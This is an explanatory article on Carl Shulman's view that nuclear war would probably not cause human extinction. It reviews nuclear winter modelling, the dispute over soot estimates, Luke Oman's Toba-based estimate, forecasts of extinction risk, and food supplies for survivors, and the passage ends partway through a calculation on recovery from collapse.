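# Carl Shulman on nuclear winter, recovery from collapse and the ranking of catastrophic risks

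## The question Shulman asked and the science of nuclear winter

Carl Shulman researches existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Since 2012 he has argued that a nuclear war fought with present arsenals would very probably leave survivors, however many people it killed. His argument depends on what the survivors would do next and on the severity of nuclear winter, the global cooling and darkening that would follow if soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for years. The argument bears on how much of the effort against catastrophic risks should go to nuclear weapons.

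Shulman made the case largely on blogs. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates the first post on Shulman's own blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, to March 2012. That October he joined the economist Robin Hanson as a co-blogger on Overcoming Bias. On 5 November 2012 he posted *Nuclear winter and human extinction* on both blogs. It is a short written exchange with Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had co-written one of the main modern papers on nuclear winter.

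### From Parfit's comparison to an empirical question

The post opens with a passage from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million people alive. Killing them too would prevent every generation that might have followed, and those generations could make up nearly all of civilized history.

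Philosophers had discussed the ethics of this at length, but Shulman complained that almost nobody had written about the factual question of how likely a nuclear war is to lead to the third outcome. The answer matters most to someone who agrees with Parfit. If a sizeable share of possible nuclear wars would kill everyone, preventing nuclear war protects the whole human future. If hardly any would, the case for prevention has to rest on the people who would die and on whatever lasting damage a war could do in other ways.

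Parfit's second outcome needs splitting, because 80 million survivors might or might not rebuild. Civilizational collapse means the loss of industrial society over most of the world, with survivors. A collapse followed by recovery is a global catastrophe, and the risk of one belongs under global catastrophic risk, the risk of killing a large share of humanity or disrupting industrial civilization worldwide. A collapse from which nobody ever recovers is an existential catastrophe even though people go on living. So the existential risk from a war has several parts:

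P(existential catastrophe | war) ≈ P(extinction) + P(collapse) × P(no recovery | collapse) + indirect risk

Here indirect risk is the chance that the war leads to a later existential catastrophe by changing politics, values or the control of weapons and technology. Shulman's exchange with Oman concerns the first term, and nuclear winter is the most obvious reason that term could be large.

### How burning cities could cause a famine

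The heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. These fires can emit many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress. Where fuel is dense and the weather is suitable, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a strong rising column of hot air.

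How long smoke stays in the atmosphere depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain and settling clear it from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. Particles in the stratosphere can last for years because they are above the weather and the air there mixes poorly vertically. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher.

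The scenario Shulman asked about comes from Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*. In a ten-year simulation with a NASA model of the atmosphere and ocean, they added 150 teragrams (Tg) of smoke, or 150 million tonnes, to the upper troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May. The smoke rose into the upper stratosphere and spread around the globe. It took 4.6 years to fall to about 37% of its initial mass, compared with one year for particles from a typical volcanic eruption. At its peak, the smoke reduced the sunlight reaching the surface by a global average of 100 watts per square metre. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo reduced it by 4 watts per square metre.

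In the 150 Tg simulation, global average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C, stayed there for years, and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. Cooling at the depth of the last ice age was about 5 °C and developed far more slowly. Summer temperatures fell by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and 30 °C over much of Eurasia, and at a grid point in Ukraine the daily minimum stayed below freezing for more than two years. Global precipitation dropped by about 45%. A second run with 50 Tg, a third as much soot, produced roughly half the cooling for about as long. Coupe and colleagues (2019) later repeated the 150 Tg case in a newer model and found equally severe cooling, although the smoke cleared faster.

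Survivors would also face more ultraviolet light, because smoke and nitrogen oxides deplete stratospheric ozone. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) reports model results that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in Vienna in spring 2026. In these results, a fairly small war in South Asia harms the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia.

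Cold, dim and dry summers cause harvests to fail. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would die as a result. They ran six scenarios, from 5 to 150 Tg of soot, through models of the major crops and wild-caught fish, and added estimates for livestock. Above 5 Tg, they found mass food shortages in almost all countries. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The largest scenario involves 4,400 weapons and 360 million direct deaths, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. In the smallest, about 255 million people starve within two years.

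These totals assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt little. Researchers who model continued trade and foods that need little or no sunlight estimate far fewer deaths. Even the worst total leaves more than a billion people alive at the end of the second year. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but the death toll would still be some way below Parfit's 99%.

Some of the scientists behind this work would not rule out a worse outcome. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist and long-standing collaborator of Robock's, lectured at Stanford in October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as blast, a number "approaching the population of the planet". It compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, a physically similar but more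 extreme shock that wiped out about three quarters of known species. The impact shows that darkness and cold can drive extinctions, but it is weaker evidence about a species that stores food, fishes and lives on every continent.

### Why estimates of the soot differ

All of the results above start with soot already high in the air. Robock and colleagues did not calculate their 150 Tg. They took it from earlier studies, whose range ran from 20 to 290 Tg, and called for new work on the true amount. The number that has to come from somewhere is roughly a product:

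soot in the stratosphere = warheads on cities × fuel burned per warhead × soot per tonne of fuel × share that gets above the rain

The soot estimate is the product of four factors, so errors in them compound. Setting each factor 50% too high gives about five times the true amount of soot, and setting each at half its true value gives a sixteenth of it.

The sharpest disagreement is between Robock's group at Rutgers University and Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Both studied the same hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Robock, Toon and their colleagues assumed that the fires would emit 6.25 Tg of soot and that rain would remove a fifth of it as it rose, leaving 5 Tg. In 2018 Reisner's team simulated the fire itself and estimated that about 0.2 Tg of soot would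 affect the climate, which is about 25 times less and too little to cause a significant nuclear winter.

Fuel accounts for part of the gap. The Los Alamos team based its burning district on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less fuel per hectare than central Karachi or Mumbai. No firestorm formed in the simulation, although one did form at Hiroshima, and this was a central objection in a comment that Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published in 2019. Reisner's team replied with two runs at much higher fuel loads, both in the range where firestorms occur. These produced violent winds, but the share of soot that reached the stratosphere in the first 40 minutes stayed close to 6%.

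That reply is weaker because the simulated air was dry. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, and *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022) concludes that dry simulations such as the Los Alamos ones should not be used to judge how high firestorm smoke rises. This is a serious problem for the low estimate, but it does not settle the argument in Rutgers' favour, because the same moisture also produces rain, which washes soot out. The National Academies list this wet removal as a major unknown.

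A third team, at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that city firestorms could lift smoke high enough to cool the climate. This gives the Rutgers figures less independent support than people sometimes assume, because the team took its figure of 5 Tg of smoke per 100 fires from the earlier papers and assumed, as a worst case, that every bomb would start a firestorm, though the Nagasaki bomb caused fires without starting one.

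Real fires have not settled the matter either. In January 1991 the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had helped to originate the nuclear winter idea, feared that smoke from Kuwait's oil wells could cool the land beneath it by 5 to 10 °C. The wells burned, but the smoke stayed too low. Sceptics still cite this failure, including a commenter under *Ho Hum Nuclear Winter*, an earlier post on Overcoming Bias. Kuwait was a good test of the forecasters, but a poor test of firestorms because an oil well is a small fire. The height of a plume grows with roughly the fourth root of the fire's power, so a firestorm a thousand times as powerful as a burning well would send its smoke between five and six times as high.

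Soot estimates also depend heavily on targeting. The 2007 paper associated 150 Tg of soot with the use of every warhead in the world, at a time when the United States and Russia had about 10,000 each. The 2022 paper gets the same amount from 4,400 weapons, partly because cities have grown and partly because warheads aimed at cities burn more on average than an entire arsenal spread across all kinds of targets. The National Academies think a country at war would more likely use around half of its arsenal. Their own large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, and they call for a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Many of those warheads would hit missile silos and bases far from any city. Soot would not fall in proportion to the number of warheads, however, because the densest targets produce most of it and an attacker might well hit them first.

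David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people if sunlight is blocked, made an intermediate estimate. He thought firestorms were about as likely as not, and his median for a full-scale war was about 30 Tg of soot, a fifth of the amount in the scenario Shulman put to Oman.

### Where the science stands in 2026

The National Academies did not take a side. Their committee ran no models of its own, excluded radioactive fallout, and gave no outcome for any of its war scenarios. It found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in fires and their emissions, and at the end, in how ecosystems and societies would respond. On the steps in between, Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagree about whether the soot would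 get there. The committee asked for a coordinated model comparison of the kind climate scientists have used for decades.

Ross, a historian, observes that university and civilian scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The laboratories have an interest in nuclear strategies that severe cooling would make suicidal. Critics of the Rutgers group charge that its members want a frightening result because it might deter war. Both suspicions may be fair, but neither is evidence of how much of a modern city would burn.

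In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, for the first UN study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel will cover effects from the first days after a war to the decades that follow. Its chair, Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, described three working groups. One will study economic, social and governmental breakdown, which matters a good deal to the prospects of recovery and which earlier climate papers mostly left out. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, confirmed in April in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the final report is due in 2027. She also spoke of "devastating, even existential consequences", but the panel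 has not yet published an estimate that supports the word "existential". The Rutgers group and its partners have released their climate and impact model output for others to use, in a 2026 data paper listed in Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*.

If Los Alamos is right about the soot, the main way nuclear war could cause extinction is ruled out. Even if Rutgers is right, answering Shulman's question still requires an estimate of how likely it is that a war that killed billions would lead to extinction. On that narrower point, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review that cites both camps, concludes that a nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly.

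### Three views of the risk

Shulman thinks a nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, who would probably rebuild. For the first claim, he draws on Oman's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in the 150 Tg scenario. He regards nuclear war as a grave threat to people now alive but ranks it below AI as a danger to the long-run future.

Denkenberger and the philosopher Toby Ord rate the existential risk higher. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put it at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, which already accounts for the chance that no war happens. Denkenberger is particularly worried about a collapse from which survivors never fully recover.

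Vasco Grilo, who has published his own models of nuclear war deaths, puts the risk of direct extinction many orders of magnitude lower. He gives weight to the Los Alamos results, and estimates that in a large war the cooling would kill 1.16 times as many people as the weapons would. In the largest scenario of Xia and colleagues, that ratio is about 14.

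## Could nuclear winter kill everyone? Luke Oman's estimate and its critics

Oman's estimate of the chance of extinction, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, assumes the 150 Tg scenario. It does not account for how likely the war is or how likely it would be to produce that much soot. In *Nuclear winter and human extinction*, Shulman asks where the estimate came from and how far to trust it.

### The Toba comparison

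Oman looked for a past climate shock similar in size and speed to a nuclear winter, and chose the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. He thought the cooling might have been as deep and lasted as long. Humanity survived, although some researchers had linked the eruption to a population bottleneck, a period when the number of humans fell very low.

Surviving one eruption proves little, so Shulman asked whether Oman was relying on a longer record. He suggested that eruptions like Toba must have happened many times in the past tens of millions of years without wiping out our prehuman ancestors, though some may have come close. The chance of extinction per eruption must then be low, and modern technology should make it lower. Oman agreed that this was his thinking.

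The record is too short to support the number by itself. Geologists widely regard Toba as the largest eruption of the past 2.6 million years. If eruptions of that size happen about once in that time, 50 million years would contain around twenty. By a common rule of thumb, when something has failed to happen in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n, which here is 15%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 eruptions without an extinction. The record is also biased, because if one of those eruptions had killed our ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. Most of Oman's confidence therefore has to come from the advantages people now have over those ancestors, who were few, lived in a small part of the world and had no stored food.

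### Who would survive, and how many would be enough

Oman expected the worst effects in the interiors of the northern continents and milder ones on southern islands such as New Zealand. In the 2007 simulation, much more of the smoke stays in the north, whereas Toba lies close to the equator and presumably spread its haze more evenly. Oman therefore treated the Southern Hemisphere as "the rate limiting step", meaning that humanity would go extinct only if people there also died out.

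Shulman offered Oman a list of possible food sources, including grain stocks, slaughtered livestock and crops in electric greenhouses. Oman chose fishing and less productive farming, and assumed that survivors would have little or no fertilizer or fuel. So his estimate does not depend on anyone keeping advanced technology running.

He also assumed that the species would need at least 1,000 to 5,000 survivors to persist, a threshold called the minimum viable population. With about 8 billion people alive, even the higher figure is one person in 1.6 million. The survivors would need to be able to reach one another, however, and 5,000 people in isolated bands of fifty would be in a much weaker position than 5,000 on one island. Oman added that a minimum at the high end might lower his estimate slightly. That looks like a slip, since needing more survivors would make extinction more likely.

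When Shulman asked whether other climate scientists would give a higher figure, Oman could not name one, but he had never seen anyone put a probability on human extinction. Oman asked two colleagues, who answered "very close to 0" and "very low probability". These replies are weak support because they came from two people Oman knew, and expertise in climate does not extend to how small groups of people survive. Oman himself said that he had not made such an estimate before and could be off base. He was also unsure about the step from 99% dead to 100%, which matters most for Parfit's comparison. He had supposed it was large, "but maybe it is not".

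### Shulman's challenge on model uncertainty

Shulman raised the problem of model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. Even a modest chance of faulty reasoning can outweigh a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. Shulman asked whether there might be a 1–10% chance that nuclear winter would threaten human survival materially more than a Toba-sized eruption. Oman put the chance that the climate effects would be materially worse than Toba's at 20–30% in the northern hemisphere and around 1–5% in the southern.

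That answer has an implication that neither of them spelled out. The total probability has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(south worse than Toba) × P(extinction | worse) + P(south not worse) × P(extinction | not worse)

Neither part can be negative, so the chance of extinction in the worse case is at most the total chance of extinction divided by the chance of the worse case. Dividing the low end of Oman's range by 5% gives a limit of 0.02%, and dividing the high end by 1% gives a limit of 1%. Oman's answers are therefore consistent only if people would almost certainly survive even if the Southern Hemisphere fared materially worse than it did after Toba.

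Human survival of Toba cannot justify that confidence, because the worse case is more severe than Toba. Someone who put extinction at 10% in that case would get a total of 0.1–0.5%, at least ten times the top of Oman's range. A ceiling of 1% on the chance of extinction in that case is defensible, because "materially worse" includes outcomes only somewhat worse than Toba, the soot clears over several years, and coastal people could still get food from the sea. A ceiling of 0.02% would need a detailed study of how people in the south would live through the cold, and Oman did not have one.

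### What Toba actually did

Oman said his estimate of Toba's climate effect was probably one of his biggest uncertainties. Later papers had suggested a weaker effect than his group had assumed. If the cooling was mild and there was still a population bottleneck, then a small shock had nearly wiped out humanity, which he said would "significantly raise extinction probabilities".

The best evidence on this point comes from Lake Chala, a crater lake on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied the lake's mud, which settles in one dark and one light layer each year. The light layers consist mostly of algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients from deeper water. The light layer just above a 0.3-millimetre band of Toba ash is thick, and the dark layer above that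 is thin, which points to a cool dry season followed by poor rains. The disturbance lasted no more than about 18 months. Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have stirred the lake to the bottom and destroyed the fine layers. The team scaled down from that limit and concluded that Toba cooled the region by at most 1 °C, and more probably by about 0.5 °C.

Park and colleagues think it unlikely that the eruption much affected people in Africa. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence that people lived much closer to the volcano both before and after the eruption. But *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) describes a gap in occupation of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after, and treats Toba as a possible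 cause. A 20,000-year gap is too long to attribute to one eruption, especially as the world was then entering an ice age.

The case that worried Oman now looks unlikely, because the evidence that Toba caused severe cooling or a population bottleneck has weakened. But if Toba cooled the climate only slightly, surviving it is little evidence that people would survive a nuclear winter. In the 150 Tg simulation the tropics cool by around 5 °C, perhaps ten times as much as the land around Lake Chala cooled after Toba. The lake is only one site, and Toba may have cooled the northern continents more. Even so, if Toba was this mild, a 150 Tg winter would very probably be worse than Toba in both hemispheres, and the 1–5% chance Oman gave for the south is far too low. His estimate of the extinction risk may still be about right, but it has to rest on geography, fishing and the number of people alive.

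### From a war to a probability per century

Oman's estimate has to be combined with the chance of a war before it can be compared with others. Luisa Rodriguez, using some data from Shulman, put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at about 0.38% a year in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). The figure matches the average of three very different numbers. A study of false alarms and near misses gave 0.9% for accidental war alone, a poll of 50 security experts gave 0.24%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 0.01% for the period up to 2021. Rodriguez called the result "deceptively precise".

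At a constant 0.38% a year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)^100 ≈ 0.32

Multiplying this by Oman's range gives a chance of extinction between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 320,000 per century if every such war reached 150 Tg, though Denkenberger estimates that most would not.

The war rate may also be too high. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The experts' figure is about 0.25% a year worldwide, and they spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, one of them between Russia and NATO. If that rivalry accounts for a fifth of the total, the century's risk of extinction falls to about a sixth of the figures above.

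Such surveys barely existed when Shulman began writing on the subject. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), he said that many people estimate the chance of a catastrophe without estimating the chance that it would lead to extinction. He suggested that forecasting tournaments could help, such as those in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock was competing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 people made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. For the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world population to below 5,000, the top of Oman's range for a viable population.

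| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman's range with Rodriguez's war rate | Extinction, if every war reaches 150 Tg | A century | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 320,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, including unrecovered collapse | A century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.074%, or 1 in 1,350 |
| Nuclear experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.55%, or 1 in 180 |
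| Grilo | Extinction | A century, at his yearly rate to 2050 | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Ord's figure covers more than extinction, but Shulman still thinks it is too high. He put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 "enough below 0.1%" that he judges work against nuclear war mainly by the deaths and disruption it would prevent.

The tournament's figures are harder to reconcile with Oman's. Its superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and its nuclear experts gave 8%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for such a catastrophe is crude, but it implies that the catastrophe would have about a 2% chance of ending in extinction according to the superforecasters, and 7% according to the experts. Oman gave at most 0.01%, even for an extreme scenario.

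Part of the gap may arise because people find it hard to think about very small probabilities. Grilo suspects that people tend to give probabilities between 1% and 99% for events whose workings they do not understand, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. There were only 13 nuclear experts in this group. Many forecasters also cited the same protections as Oman, such as remote islands and the likely concentration of targets in the north. They disagreed most about how severe a nuclear winter would be. But they were also forecasting almost eight decades of change. The superforecasters' average yearly risk up to 2100 was between seven and eight times their yearly risk up to 2030, so most of the risk they forecast falls after 2030, when conditions may differ from today's.

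### Grilo's much smaller number

Grilo's estimate is 5.93 in a trillion per year, and he reached it by two routes. One starts from deaths in past wars. Grilo fitted 111 statistical models to them, extrapolated to a war that kills everyone, and got 6.36 in 100 trillion per year. The other follows the steps of a nuclear war:

1.31% (a nuclear attack in a given year) × 4.22% (enough soot to leave the world short of calories) × 1 in a million (extinction, given that shortage) ≈ 5.5 in 10 billion

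He then took the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product. An ordinary average would be about 47 times higher, because a very low estimate reduces a geometric mean much more. Someone placing a bet should instead weight each risk estimate by how likely it is to be right.

The weakest step is the one-in-a-million figure. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year. He argues that humans would be in the position of an ordinary mammal only once their food supply had failed. But a species' average lifespan includes all its good years, and the estimate should use the chance of extinction in one of its worst. Replacing that figure with Oman's range raises the second route's result to between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 1.8 million per century, not far from the worked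 example above.

Grilo has better evidence for survival than the mammal comparison. In Xia and colleagues' model, Australia's combined output of major crops and sea fish is 24% above normal in the second year after a 150 Tg war. Whole countries could therefore have enough to eat even if the world average were below subsistence, provided they keep their food.

Critics replied that when a model gives such a small probability, nearly all the real risk lies outside the model. Giving a yearly chance of 6 in a trillion is like making 170 billion independent predictions and expecting to be wrong once. Before 2008, bankers' models gave extremely low odds for the mortgage losses that then occurred. If there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the overall estimate should be at least 1 in a million, however small the risk is otherwise.

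Grilo answered that ignorance makes an estimate less certain but does not necessarily make the risk larger. He noted that the human body is also hard to model, yet nobody expects a person to grow ten metres tall. He added that his estimate of one in a million already allows for unknown causes, and that his model would have to leave out 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters to be right.

The critics have the stronger case. The height of human bodies is a poor parallel, because billions of people have been measured and no one has observed a war between large nuclear arsenals. An estimate can also easily miss 99.9998% of a risk if the part it models is close to zero. In 2013, GiveWell recorded Shulman making the general point, while discussing climate change, that ultra-low estimates often come from strong assumptions that cannot support them. He also warned of an error in the other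 direction, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to publish on it. On this evidence the direct risk is small, but nobody can show that it is as small as Grilo estimates.

### Larger arsenals

In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) agreed with the post's view of current arsenals, but warned that the chance of extinction in an all-out war "can go much higher if the problem gets worse".

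Shulman argued that countries could afford far larger nuclear arsenals. The world had about 14,000 warheads in 2020, down from more than 70,000 at the Cold War peak, though economies had grown much larger. The United States was spending about a thirtieth of its GDP on its armed forces, compared with about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s. A tenth of its GDP of about $21 trillion would be $2.1 trillion a year. Half of that would buy between 10,500 and 21,000 intercontinental missiles a year, at $50–100 million each with everything included. Shulman's figure was 20,000 or more a year each for the United States and China. At five warheads per missile, ten years of such spending by both countries would produce between one and two million warheads. He thought mass production would reduce the cost, and that AI and robotics could raise the totals by orders of magnitude if they greatly sped up economic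 growth.

Oman had already considered arsenals of this size. In 2012 Shulman asked him about an arsenal a hundred times larger, and suggested that the damage would grow less than proportionally because there are only so many cities to burn. Oman agreed that more weapons would make a difference, but a less than proportional one. He thought that beyond a certain number, the most important factor was how far the Southern Hemisphere was involved.

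That condition makes Shulman's scenario more dangerous than the number of cities alone suggests. Countries with a few thousand warheads have little reason to use them on New Zealand or Argentina. With a million, they could strike every possible refuge and still have most of their weapons left. Fallout would also become a global danger instead of a regional one. A one-megaton bomb exploded at ground level can spread dangerous fallout over roughly 8,000 square kilometres, so covering the world's land would take nearly 19,000 of them, perfectly spaced. Present arsenals have fewer warheads than that, and most are far less powerful. Shulman noted that designers could also change the composition of warheads to greatly increase radiation, and that a war on this scale would probably involve other weapons of mass destruction.

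No country is building warheads at anything like this rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, with about 9,600 in military stockpiles and the rest awaiting dismantlement. The total has been falling because the United States and Russia are still taking apart old weapons, but China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In 2022 the median superforecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute expected 13,500 warheads in military inventories by 2040, less than a fifth of the Cold War peak.

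## Would survivors eat and rebuild?

Oman assumed that survivors would live on fish and poor harvests. Shulman had examined the food supply in more detail six months earlier, in *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012) on Reflective Disequilibrium. He thought nuclear winters, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes would all do their worst damage by cutting food production, because each of them dims the sun. He therefore asked what people could eat during a year with almost no farming.

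### A year without harvests

At the time the world grew about 2.3 billion tonnes of cereals a year and held about 22% of that in store, or 80 days' supply. People ate only 46% of the grain. Livestock ate 34%, and the rest was used for seed, biofuel and industry or spoiled. If people slaughtered the animals and stopped making biofuel, the same stocks would last nearly half a year. Shulman thought the slaughter might add about as much food as the grain stocks. That estimate looks high, because the world produced about 300 million tonnes of meat a year and had about 500 million tonnes of grain in store.

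Fishing fleets were landing about 90 million tonnes of wild fish a year, and Shulman suggested catching as much as possible before the dim light made fish stocks collapse. Shops and homes held perhaps a few weeks of food, and well-fed people could live largely off body fat for weeks or months. He also listed stranger sources, including fungi and termites that feed on dead forests, greenhouses lit by wind or geothermal power, and food that microbes make from fossil fuels, which he added at Denkenberger's suggestion.

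Shulman concluded that these sources could plausibly keep most people alive for a year without agriculture, and a smaller population for much longer. A reader asked why he had assumed one year, when a nuclear winter might stop farming for several. His claim about a smaller population covers that case. Food for 4 billion people for one year would feed 400 million for ten years if it did not spoil. Even if survivors lost 99.9% of it, the rest would feed 400,000 people for ten years, which is 80 times the upper end of Oman's range for a viable population.

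The post therefore makes a strong case that humanity would avoid extinction, but a much weaker one that it would avoid mass famine. Shulman's total assumes that people collect food efficiently and share it to save the most lives. He pointed out that a war would kill essential workers, disrupt transport and destroy some of the stored food. In a later comment he agreed that social collapse and infighting "drive a wedge between the technically feasible and practical".

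### Food that needs little sunlight

Food stocks would run out during a long winter, so feeding billions of people would take new production. Denkenberger began working on this problem in 2011 after reading a paper on fungi that ended by suggesting mushrooms might rule the world after humans went extinct. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter*, that he had wondered why people couldn't eat the mushrooms and survive. Shulman was the only other person he knew of who had been thinking along these lines. Storing more food would work in principle, but five years' supply for everyone would cost many trillions of dollars, and buying it quickly would raise prices enough to kill millions of poor people. Denkenberger instead co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that studies foods people could produce in bulk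 before stocks ran out.

Some of these foods get their energy from sources other than current sunlight. Certain bacteria live on methane, so factories could feed them natural gas and harvest them as protein. Wood contains cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest. In 80,000 Hours' *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, Denkenberger explains that paper mills already do the energy-intensive work of grinding wood, and that breaking the cellulose into edible sugar would not take much more work. More familiar options include seaweed farms, greenhouses and moving hardy crops to places that stay warm enough.

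*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review that Denkenberger co-wrote, shows that much of the gain would come from crops farmers already grow. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops. A chicken needs about 8 calories of feed to yield one calorie of food, and cattle need more than 30. The maize that the United States used for biofuel in 2022 would have met the calorie needs of about 600 million people. The review cites an estimate that, in a severe loss of sunlight, the world would have 15% of the calories it needs if nobody adapted. Diverting feed and biofuel crops to people, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less would raise that to 51%, and new foods would have to supply the rest.

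With 51% of the food it needs, the world could feed about half its people properly or leave everyone on half rations, so the outcome depends heavily on trade and public order. Assuming that countries keep trading goods and sharing information, Denkenberger expected about 10% of people to survive on stored food alone, 30% if governments learned of the alternatives in time, and 60–80% if they had research and plans ready. Grilo objects in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* that extra production would not save people in poor importing countries once trade had stopped. A plausible reply is that governments would be less inclined to close their borders if they knew they could produce more food, but no government has faced a shortage on this scale.

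These plans also depend on fuel and electricity. García Martínez and colleagues cite figures showing that without synthetic fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields would fall by 35% for rice and 48% for maize, even with normal sunlight. A full-scale nuclear war could block sunlight and disable industry at the same time, and factories making sugar or bacterial protein would then stop too.

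Recovery depends less on the world average than on the best-placed countries. García Martínez and colleagues think New Zealand and Uruguay, like Australia, might feed themselves at 150 Tg without diverting any crops. Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for meat and biofuel. If a few such countries kept their governments and power grids running, industrial civilization would shrink but not disappear. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* warns that refugees might overwhelm New Zealand, and doubts that New Zealanders could or would drive them away by force.

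### From survival to recovery

GiveWell's notes of its September 2013 conversation with Shulman record his view that the probability of extinction or permanent collapse "still appears low" even given a nuclear war, because the effects of a nuclear winter become less deadly over time and allow recovery. The quoted words are GiveWell's paraphrase and don't include a number. According to the notes, he also expects civilization descended from Earth's to exist in a million years. In later forum comments, he estimated the probability of direct extinction but not of a failure to recover.

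Even after sunlight returned, survivors would still need enough people, skills and time. Luisa Rodriguez examined the first two in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* William MacAskill, who later wrote a chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), advised on the wider project. Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems failing at once for more than six months. She judged how likely each of three catastrophes was to cause extinction within about a generation.

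| Share killed at first | People left | Other damage | Extinction, according to Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure, more severe winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the second case she expects starvation and fighting to reduce the population further, to between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions. Most survivors would live where farming was still possible, especially in Australia and New Zealand and perhaps in South America and Central Africa. She thinks the chance of extinction rises above 50% only when the initial catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people.

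Her reasoning relies on survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

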